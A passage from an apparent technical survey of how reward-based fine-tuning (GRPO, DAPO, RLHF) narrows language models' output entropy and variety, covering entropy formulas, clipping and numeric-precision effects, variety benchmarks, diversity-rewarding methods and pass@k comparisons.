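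The two studies differ mainly because of how much the model had left to learn. Choshen and colleagues used rewards to train the model on the same kind of data it had already been trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found gains of at most about half a point in the same setting, in line with the 0.42 that Choshen's group reported. When a real reward adds so little, a small side effect can produce a gain of the same size.

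The two groups also got conflicting results with a baseline. In the translation runs by Choshen's group, subtracting a baseline stopped the model from learning, which they took as a sign that the reward was not causing the model's improvement. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's runs, a baseline improved REINFORCE in both settings. Neither paper explains this conflict.

Part of the original result also remains untested. On familiar data, the constant reward added 0.41 BLEU points in one study and 0.01 in the other, but it hardly sharpened the model in the second study, so we can't tell from that run whether sharpening raises BLEU. Sharpening every distribution evenly cannot change greedy output, because the most likely token remains the same. With a BLEU reward on familiar talks, however, greedy decoding gained 0.35 points, while a beam of five gained only 0.12, so training must have changed the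 ranking of some tokens.

The reply restores the case for the reward, but it also strengthens the evidence that reward training narrows a model's output distribution. The clearest evidence is in the last row of the table, where likelihood training on the new talks raised the top token's probability by 25%. The reward methods raised it by about 90% to 100% on the same source sentences and produced worse translations.

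### GRPO and the entropy of a token

Developers now often train large language models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the answers in a group sampled for the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the log-probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

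Under GRPO, if two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A constant reward has no effect, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The peakiness effect in its original form therefore cannot occur.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a learned reward and found that the entropy of the first token of its replies fell steadily throughout training. That token depends only on the prompt, so differences in earlier text cannot distort comparisons between stages of training.

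Part of Tomihari's explanation is that a network shares its weights across all inputs. The network turns the prefix into a vector before it scores the vocabulary, and vectors for different texts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 (1 would mean the same direction). An update that favours a token after one prefix therefore tends to favour it after many others. First-token entropy is an imperfect measure, though, because it would be low for a model that opens most replies with "Certainly!", like the ones Chang and colleagues trained, even if the rest of each reply stayed varied.

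Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived a formula for how one update changes the entropy H of a next-token distribution. If the model sampled token k, then for small steps

ΔH ≈ −α (S_k − Σ p_i S_i), where S_i = p_i (H + log p_i)

Here α is the learning rate times the advantage, with a correction if the model has changed since it drew the sample. S is large for tokens that are likely compared with the rest of the distribution.

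For the three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with natural logarithms, S is 0.23 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.14 for C. The probability-weighted average is 0.10. Rewarding A therefore changes entropy by −0.13α, rewarding B by +0.19α and rewarding C by +0.24α. Penalties have the opposite signs. If the advantage is unrelated to the token, these changes cancel on average. If A leads to correct answers and B and C lead to wrong ones, every update lowers entropy, because each one either rewards A or penalises B or C.

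*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proved a related result for networks that share weights. To a first approximation, entropy falls when more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. This is normal for a competent model, whose common answers are right more often than its rare ones.

Wang and colleagues tested their analysis by blocking some updates during training on mathematics problems. For correct answers, entropy rose out of control when they blocked updates on tokens with a positive S, and kept falling when they blocked updates on tokens with a negative S. Both effects reversed for wrong answers. Blocking only extreme tokens in wrong answers slowed the loss of entropy. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out problems from 53.0% to as much as 61.9%, although a 7-billion-parameter model gained less than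 two points. At least in the larger model, better accuracy did not require losing as much entropy.

### What a small group of samples does

The formula for a single token treats the advantage as given. In practice, the advantage is estimated from a handful of samples, and a correct answer that isn't among them gets no credit.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* that when all correct answers earn the same reward, the ideal penalised optimum makes each of them more probable, but the optimum for a single group of samples may not. The single-group optimum multiplies the probability of every answer missing from the group by the same factor, which is below one whenever the sampled correct answers were more probable than the sampled wrong ones.

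Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to answer A, 0.1 to B and 0.4 to C, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. It samples eight answers and gets A five times and C three times. With a penalty strength of 1, the optimum for this group raises A to 0.70 and lowers C to 0.21, but it lowers B to 0.086. B loses probability only because it wasn't sampled, which happens in 43% of groups of eight. B gains probability when it is sampled, but each loss makes it less likely to be sampled again.

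Fan and colleagues showed this with a small classifier that had to label a Persian cat, where "Cat" and "Persian" both earned a reward of 1. In every setting the model eventually gave nearly all its probability to one of the two labels, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The collapse was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with GRPO's standardised advantages. Training on Persian cats also reduced the model's accuracy on Siamese cats, which it never saw in training, and accuracy fell more when the two inputs were more similar.

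Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that sampling noise alone lowers entropy over many updates. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so if a distribution moves at random but does not change on average, its average entropy falls. This happened in the three-token table. Their proof assumes that entropy is also concave in the network's weights along each update, which is not guaranteed for real networks.

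The argument implies that entropy should fall on average even when every output earns −1, so that each step makes the sampled token less likely. In the three-token example, the most common step penalises the most likely token and raises entropy from 1.30 to 1.37 bits. But the rarer steps lower it to 1.11 or 1.13, and the average is again 1.27. Huang and colleagues trained a language model with this reward and saw the rare but pronounced drops in entropy they had predicted.

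If noise contributes to the drop in entropy, reducing the noise should make the drop smaller. In their reinforcement learning runs, entropy fell less with the usual baseline methods for reducing noise than without them, and the final reward on the training data was similar.

### Clipping, reused samples and rounding

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so many training programs use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that produced the batch. A rule called clipping keeps the model from drifting too far by limiting the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2.

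The upper clipping limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, and it restricts rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens in correct answers, whose gains would increase entropy. For this reason, DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability.

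Petrenko and colleagues compared algorithms by training two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent completes tasks by operating apps. GRPO, which used each batch twice, reduced entropy by nearly 90%, considerably more than RLOO, which used each batch once. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, unlike RLOO, but a third algorithm that reused samples without that division behaved much like GRPO, so reuse is the likelier cause of the larger drop.

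Clipping cannot fully explain the collapse either. *STARE* (2026) points out that clipping rarely acts when training uses each batch only once, because the ratio then stays close to 1. The paper adds that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

Petrenko's group found that rounding also pushes entropy down. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The software computes the clipping ratio as the exponential of the difference between two such numbers, so errors that are symmetric in the logarithm make the ratio too high on average. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 turn a ratio of 1 into 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. As a result, tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment.

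Petrenko and colleagues fixed this by computing the ratio at full precision and training in a different 16-bit format with finer rounding. With both changes, entropy rose in a DAPO run on AppWorld where it had previously collapsed. They conclude that numerical precision may also have caused some of the collapses others have reported. They showed the reversal in one setting, so we don't know how many earlier results are affected.

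Petrenko's group took models trained on one task and continued training them on the other. The models that had lost entropy under GRPO did worse on the second task than those trained with methods that preserve entropy, presumably because the GRPO models no longer sampled enough different attempts to learn from.

### The objective or the optimiser

These explanations all concern how training proceeds, but Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse follows from the objective. In their account, maximising expected reward causes collapse even with perfect exploration and no noise, because the formula for expected reward multiplies each outcome's reward by its current probability.

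Their theorem applies to a model with one logit per outcome that follows the exact gradient. Write a_i for the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. Then the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.3 and answer B a probability of 0.2. Both are correct and receive a reward of 1, while wrong answers, with a total probability of 0.5, receive 0. The average reward is 0.5, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 and B's at 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. A's probability therefore grows relative to B's, although both receive the same reward. Solving these equations without sampling error until 99% of answers are correct leaves A 4.8 times as likely as B, up from 1.5 times at the start.

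The calculation supports the claim that narrowing can occur without noise, but it does not show that the objective causes it. A and B have equal rewards, so expected reward does not depend on how they divide the probability. The drift comes from taking gradient steps on logits. The ideal penalised update that Huang and colleagues analyse would keep the ratio of A to B at 1.5. For answers with equal rewards, the narrowing therefore comes from the optimiser, in the broad sense of everything that turns an objective into a change of weights.

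Sinha and colleagues also overstate their case by calling collapse inevitable under expected reward. If only A and B are possible, both have an advantage of zero and the exact gradient does not change their probabilities. The paper also states that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but a penalty adds a term to the gradient, and the penalised optimum keeps the ratio finite. Their conclusion is correct for the unpenalised objective when rewards differ.

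Their correction, which divides each reward by the outcome's share of the samples, works well whichever part is at fault. In the example, the average change is then 0.4 for A's logit and 0.6 for B's, so the rarer answer catches up. They tested this on problems with many valid solutions and measured the share of valid solutions that the trained model produced when sampled repeatedly:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
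|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in variety of any method discussed here, but they depend on recognising when two outputs reach the same outcome. In a group of essays, every text is different, so each has the same share of the samples. The correction then multiplies all rewards by the same number, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The results also varied with group size. On the causal graphs, with the same lower limit on the estimated shares, groups of 16, 32 and 64 samples gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

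Some of the fall in entropy is simply the result of learning. For a reward that is either right or wrong, Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy over whole answers into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρ H_correct + (1 − ρ) H_wrong

where ρ is accuracy, h(ρ) is at most one bit, and the other two entropies describe the variety within correct and within wrong answers. In their measurements wrong answers were usually several times as varied as correct ones. With illustrative values of 20 bits for correct answers and 60 for wrong ones, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the total from about 45 bits to 29. The variety of correct answers has not changed at all.

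Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, report a similar difference for single tokens. Failed answers generally had a higher average token entropy than successful ones, even among answers to the same question. Across six training objectives and two model sizes, how entropy changed during training did not predict which model would reason most accurately. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy rose sharply in some training runs as their reward collapsed.

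Huang and colleagues used their split to design a penalty that acts only on changes within the correct answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, this penalty led to higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved a similar amount of variety among correct answers. This suggests that much of the variety an ordinary penalty preserves is among wrong answers.

None of these studies measures how much of the entropy lost in one run comes from the objective and how much from the optimiser. The objective explains the removal of wrong answers and any preference among good answers with different rewards, while the optimiser explains narrowing among answers with equal rewards. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists studies that trace this narrowing to several parts of the procedure, including clipping, reused samples and early confidence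 at a few decisive tokens. The best evidence on the relative effects of the objective and the optimiser comes from Petrenko's comparisons, which kept the task reward fixed. Changing the algorithm greatly affected how much entropy remained, and changing the number format helped turn a fall in entropy into a rise. The optimiser therefore probably determines most of the avoidable loss in typical runs on tasks with automatic checks.

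Better optimisation will not remove all of the entropy loss. Petrenko and colleagues note that even RLOO, with fresh samples for every update, can reduce entropy by a meaningful amount if the starting model already tends to produce rewarded answers.

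## Measurements of variety in open-ended writing

Token entropy treats two wordings of the same joke as different outputs, so a model with high entropy might still tell only one joke. To study stories, summaries and suggestions, researchers instead sample several complete texts and measure how much they differ.

### Words, distances and meanings

The oldest measures count word sequences. The simplest divides the number of distinct sequences of a given length in a set of texts by the total number of sequences of that length. Longer texts repeat more sequences, so many researchers correct the measure for length.

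Another measure uses sentence embeddings. A network turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar content get similar vectors. Variety is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. Researchers can also count distinct meanings. They usually use a classifier to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, then group the equivalent texts and count the groups.

These measures can disagree. Suppose two models each answer "Suggest a pet" three times. The first writes "Get a dog", "Dogs are wonderful companions" and "Consider adopting some friendly hound". All nine pairs of adjacent words are distinct, for a score of 1.0, but all three answers suggest a dog. The second writes "You should get a dog", then repeats the sentence with "cat" and then "parrot" in place of "dog". Only six of its twelve word pairs are distinct, for a score of 0.5, but it suggests three different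 pets.

Measured variety also depends on which texts are compared. A model that always writes the same summary of a given article has no variety within that prompt, but its summaries of 500 different articles can vary a great deal.

### Reward training against supervised fine-tuning

Most later work starts from a comparison that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts using supervised fine-tuning, which raises the likelihood of example replies. They then trained it further with a reward model built from human preferences. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

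The reward-trained model's summaries of a single post were much less varied, both in word sequences and in embedding distance. Across summaries of different posts, the difference was small. A third measure, based on whether sentences from two summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. Measured by wording and embedding distance, these summaries varied across posts at least as much as the supervised model's ordinary ones. Selecting for high reward therefore does not by itself explain why the reward-trained model's summaries of different posts were more alike.

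A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. The formula for the penalised optimum predicts the opposite, so these runs probably did not reach that optimum.

For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected that this result was due to their measures, which suit short texts, and to the reward-trained model's longer replies.

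*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarisation comparison with four base models. The table gives the share of distinct word sequences (averaged over lengths of one to five words) and the embedding similarity of ten summaries of the same post.

| Base model | Different sequences, supervised | Different sequences, reward-trained | Similarity, supervised | Similarity, reward-trained |
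|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Every model lost variety on both measures. The length-corrected count fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73 for Gemma-2B, so some of the drop in the second column probably comes from longer summaries. The similarity between Gemma-2B's replies also rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues found no effect.

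### Released models and their training stages

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on requests that have many good answers, such as telling a riddle, naming an African capital or recommending a car. Each model answered 1,100 such prompts ten times. A classifier then grouped answers together if a user who had seen one would not benefit from seeing another. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so small measured differences between models mean little.

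GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. The smallest models gave the most, with 6.7 for Llama-3.2-1B and 5.7 for Gemma-2-2B. In the Gemma family, the number fell as model size increased, to 3.3 at 9 billion parameters and 3.0 at 27 billion. The pattern is less regular elsewhere. For example, the Llama model with 405 billion parameters gave 3.2 different answers, more than the 2.5 from the one with 70 billion.

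A second score, on a scale up to 10, combines variety with quality. It assumes a user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time and gains nothing from repeats. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × 10, or about 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4. Llama-3.2-1B gave many different answers but scored only 2.8 because they were often poor.

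Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave answers about as varied as the researchers'. These models could therefore produce other answers, but rarely did in independent samples.

Hu and colleagues credit this work with showing that each stage of post-training reduces variety. But the benchmark results cover only finished models, so evidence about individual stages has to come from developers who release a copy of the model after each stage.

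*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured the variety of OLMo-2-7B's replies before and after each of three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reward model) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers gave a separate base model nine replies to a prompt, measured how hard the tenth was for that model to predict, and multiplied the result by a term that lowers the score of incoherent text. On general instructions, OLMo's base model scored 0.481, and the scores after the three stages were 0.329, 0.286 and 0.281. Reinforcement learning accounted for only 0.005 of the total drop of 0.200.

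*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three training routes that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's figure, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
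| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The supervised examples for Think were reasoning traces from two other models, while those for Instruct came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data affects when variety disappears. That is plausible, but the two routes differ in more than their data, because the Instruct route started its supervised stage from the already narrowed Think model.

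RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety on story prompts, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce variety. Its rewards were mostly for things like mathematics and code, and training had apparently changed its stories little. A judge model preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think and Instruct.

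Whether the stories became more or less varied also depends on the measure. From the base model to the finished Think model, the length-corrected count of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told more similar stories in more varied wording. Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0, which may have made it repeat itself and lowered its count of word sequences.

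Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because developers change the training data, prompts and objective together from one stage to the next. The order of the stages also matters, since a last stage that starts from a narrow model has little variety left to remove. A forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, questioned whether there was a strong argument that training on human feedback narrows models more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The Olmo results support that doubt for one family of models, but in the experiments by Kirk's and Sun's groups, reward training caused a large further loss of variety after supervised fine-tuning.

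### A number from 1 to 10

Most open-ended requests have no agreed standard for how varied the replies should be. A request for a random number from 1 to 10 is an exception, because each number should come up a tenth of the time. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, and that Llama-2-13B-chat put more than 60% of its probability on 5. If one number has a probability of 60% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.2 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a uniform draw.

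Quality cannot explain this, since no number is better than another. But the examples do not show that post-training is the cause. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, so a base model could learn the pattern from human text. In the *NoveltyBench* examples, GPT-4o rolled an imaginary 20-sided die five times and gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The eight researchers gave numbers ranging from 7 to 20, and six of them also gave 13 or higher. The experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues provides better evidence about the cause. Reward training on a choice between 1 and 2 nearly always left the model with a single favourite.

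### Counting only good answers

A model's outputs can be extremely varied but nonsensical, so some losses of variety are improvements. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", the variety among outputs that are good enough to use. One of its tests has 108 programming tasks that describe the input but don't specify what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input. Two valid programs count as different if they return different results for any test input.

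Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models were often less varied than supervised ones on measures that ignore quality. They were more varied than both supervised and base models on measures that account for quality, for both programs and stories. However, when the comparison included only valid programs, those from preference-trained models were again less varied. These models scored higher for programs on the measures that account for quality because they wrote many more valid ones.

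The scoring formula affects this result. For programs, the pairwise score also treats a valid program and a broken one as different. If a model writes one valid program and nine broken ones, nine of the 45 pairs count as different, for a score of 0.20. If five are valid and all five do the same thing, the score rises to 0.56, although the model has still written only one distinct valid program. A model that writes ten valid programs, five of each of two kinds, also scores 0.56. Shypula and colleagues also define a simpler score, the number of different valid programs divided by the number sampled, which gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in these three cases.

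For stories, the formula multiplies the quality scores of both texts by their dissimilarity. A pair with quality 0.5 and dissimilarity 0.8 scores 0.20, and a pair with quality 0.9 and dissimilarity 0.4 scores 0.32. The formula counts quality twice, which helps preference-trained models. This weighting suits a user who wants every sample to be usable, but a novelist willing to skim fifty weak ideas for one surprising one might still prefer the base model.

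Another problem, common in comparisons of released models, is that the models differ in more than the training method. In the older Llama 2 family, the supervised and DPO versions come from one recipe (Tülu 2), while the reinforcement learning version is Meta's own chat model.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety among all outputs and then among correct outputs only, to see how much of it came from removing errors. Among correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with strict format rules, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming benchmark and under 10% for another. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all the loss on some tasks and little of it on others. Making the same comparison for stories would require first deciding which stories are good.

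### The effect of the chat format

Chat models receive each request inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Yun, An and colleagues (*The Price of Format*, 2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with the template and as plain text. Plain text produced more varied replies in 41 of 45 comparisons. On three story tasks, the average embedding distance rose from 0.24 with the template to 0.39 with plain text for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.44 to 0.56 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The Tulu model had only supervised fine-tuning, so the template effect does not depend on reward training.

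The special markers were not essential to the loss of variety. Replacing them with meaningless ones made replies only slightly more varied, and even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", replies were less varied than with a bare instruction. With the full template, next-token entropy was lower early in the reply. Yun and colleagues suggest that the format cues habits the model learned in training. If so, the weights still hold a wider distribution that the usual prompt does not bring out.

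These tests do not show what share of the total loss comes from the format, because they include no base models for comparison. Some of the extra variety may also be of little use. In their tuning experiments, Yun and colleagues found that reply quality depends mainly on prompting the model in the same format it was trained on, and plain text does not match that format.

Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base OLMo-2 model plain prompts and the later versions a chat template, so the large drop in variety at supervised fine-tuning includes any effect of the template. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. This recovered almost no variety, apart from a small gain on stories.

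### Rewarding variety and quality together

If training narrows a model because the reward ignores variety, an obvious remedy is to include it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING:

1. Sample eight replies to a prompt and score the quality of each with a reward model.
2. Use a classifier to group replies that mean the same thing.
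3. For each reply, find the share of the other replies that mean something different.
4. Multiply the quality score by that share and use the product as the reward.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug" and have a quality of 0.9. The other two each differ from all the rest and have a quality of 0.7. The average quality is 0.8, so ordinary training would make the pun more probable and the other jokes less probable. Under DARLING, each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, while the other jokes keep their 0.7. The average reward is now 0.65, so training makes the pun less probable and the other jokes more probable.

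Li and colleagues trained two Llama chat models on 10,000 user prompts. The win rates below compare the models' replies with a fixed set of reference replies, with GPT-4o as the judge. The number of distinct meanings in ten replies and the share of distinct four-word sequences were measured on the *NoveltyBench* prompts.

| Model | Win rate | Meanings | Different sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
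| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

The GRPO rows give better evidence about cause than any comparison of released stages, because they differ from the rows above only in reward training. Ordinary reward training removed 61% of the smaller model's different meanings and 22% of the larger one's. The count of word sequences barely changed for the smaller model and rose for the larger one. The size of the effect depends on the setting, since GX-Chen and colleagues saw almost no loss of distinct answers when they trained a smaller chat model with GRPO.

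DARLING kept or increased variety while producing better replies, so quality can improve without a loss of variety. However, its classifier was trained on the same human-labelled pairs as *NoveltyBench*'s, so the benchmark measures something close to what DARLING optimises. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may explain part of the difference.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) found weaker results when it retrained DARLING on another 8-billion-parameter model as a baseline for a rival method. With the original choice of prompts, embedding distance on *NoveltyBench* rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.00. With a different mixture of prompts, distance rose only to 0.28 and quality improved to 5.24.

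The rival method, MoDA, gives each reply a numbered role and rewards it for differing from the nearest other reply, provided its quality passes a threshold. On the same test, MoDA reached a distance of 0.47 and a quality of 5.47. When the model reasoned before answering, distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80 but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The replies come from prompts with different role numbers, so these figures do not describe the model's distribution for any single prompt.

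### One fault or several

Hu and colleagues argue that lost variety and misplaced confidence are both forms of miscalibration, a mismatch between what a model produces and what it should match. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | What the model produces | What it should match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | The distribution the user asked for | Answering 7 most of the time |
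| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | Insisting that "strawberry" has two Rs |
| Distributional | A spread of valid outputs | A reference distribution | Telling the same few stories |
| Metacognitive | A judgement of its own ability | Its actual success | Reasoning at length about 2 + 3 |

They call the framework "diagnostic rather than causal", which would make it a classification. But they later describe the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty as a root cause that developers should target, and dismiss separate remedies as patches. For example, a higher temperature adds variety without teaching the model which questions need it. Sending each request to a specialised model does not solve the problem either, because the program that chooses the model also has to judge its own uncertainty.

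Lack of variety and poor calibration can each occur without the other. A model that always names Nairobi when asked for an African capital, with full confidence, is perfectly calibrated because it is right every time, but its answers have no variety. A model that names every African capital equally often but reports 60% confidence gives varied answers and is underconfident, since all of them are correct. If the two problems had the same cause, they should tend to appear together and respond to the same remedy.

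Models can also be miscalibrated in opposite directions. The base models that Cao and colleagues tested had too much entropy in long texts, while a chat model that repeats one story has too little. These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

Reward training is sometimes a shared cause of these effects. In the 60/40 question, maximising reward both removes an answer and makes the model overconfident. The training objective explains both effects without the four-part scheme.

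The scheme is more useful for making researchers state what a model's outputs should match. Factual claims should match the facts, but someone has to choose the target for car recommendations. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably recommend the same car every time, while a crowd would name many. Whether a model should answer like the person or the crowd depends on what its users need.

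## Tests with many attempts at the same problem

When a problem has a checkable answer, varied attempts can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Researchers test this by sampling tens or hundreds of answers to the same problem from a model before and after reward training.

### Pass@k

An automatic check usually scores each attempt, as in training with verifiable rewards. An attempt gets 1 if its final answer is correct or its program passes the test cases, and 0 otherwise. The check does not examine the reasoning behind the answer.

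Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Since p is unknown, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

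Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reward training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But in 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second. Its pass@100 is therefore about 93%, while the trained model's is 50%. The base model's pass@k is higher from k = 14 onward. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one answer, but not for someone who can generate 100 answers and check them all.

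### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared each of four starting models with a version that other researchers had trained by GRPO to give correct answers. The starting models were three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, a hard American competition. In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already received some post-training.

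With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better than the base models, in one comparison by nearly 30 percentage points. The base models improved faster as k increased and overtook the trained models when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that its starting model had solved.

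Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes the base model's existing correct solutions more probable but adds no new ones. They also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's solutions as on its own more typical solutions. This is weak evidence, both because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity averages over every token, so a single decisive step hardly affects it. If the base model gives that step a probability of one in a thousand, the step raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

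The paper's own training runs gave less uniform results than its comparison of released models. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
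| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain at k = 1 and had lost almost nothing at k = 256. The five other algorithms tested gave similar results. All six scored higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on the Omni-MATH test problems. The clear losses came with further training on the same problems.

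Lower entropy explains only part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and greatly reduced pass@128. A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model outperformed its base model at every k, so the limit does not apply to all further training.

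### Lucky answers

With enough attempts, a model can also find a correct answer by luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability questions with only 30 different answers across the test set. With 8,192 attempts per question, the starting model solved every question. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would solve about 99% of them with just 128 attempts per question. AIME has more possible answers, the whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 1,024 random guesses per problem would still solve about 64% of the problems.

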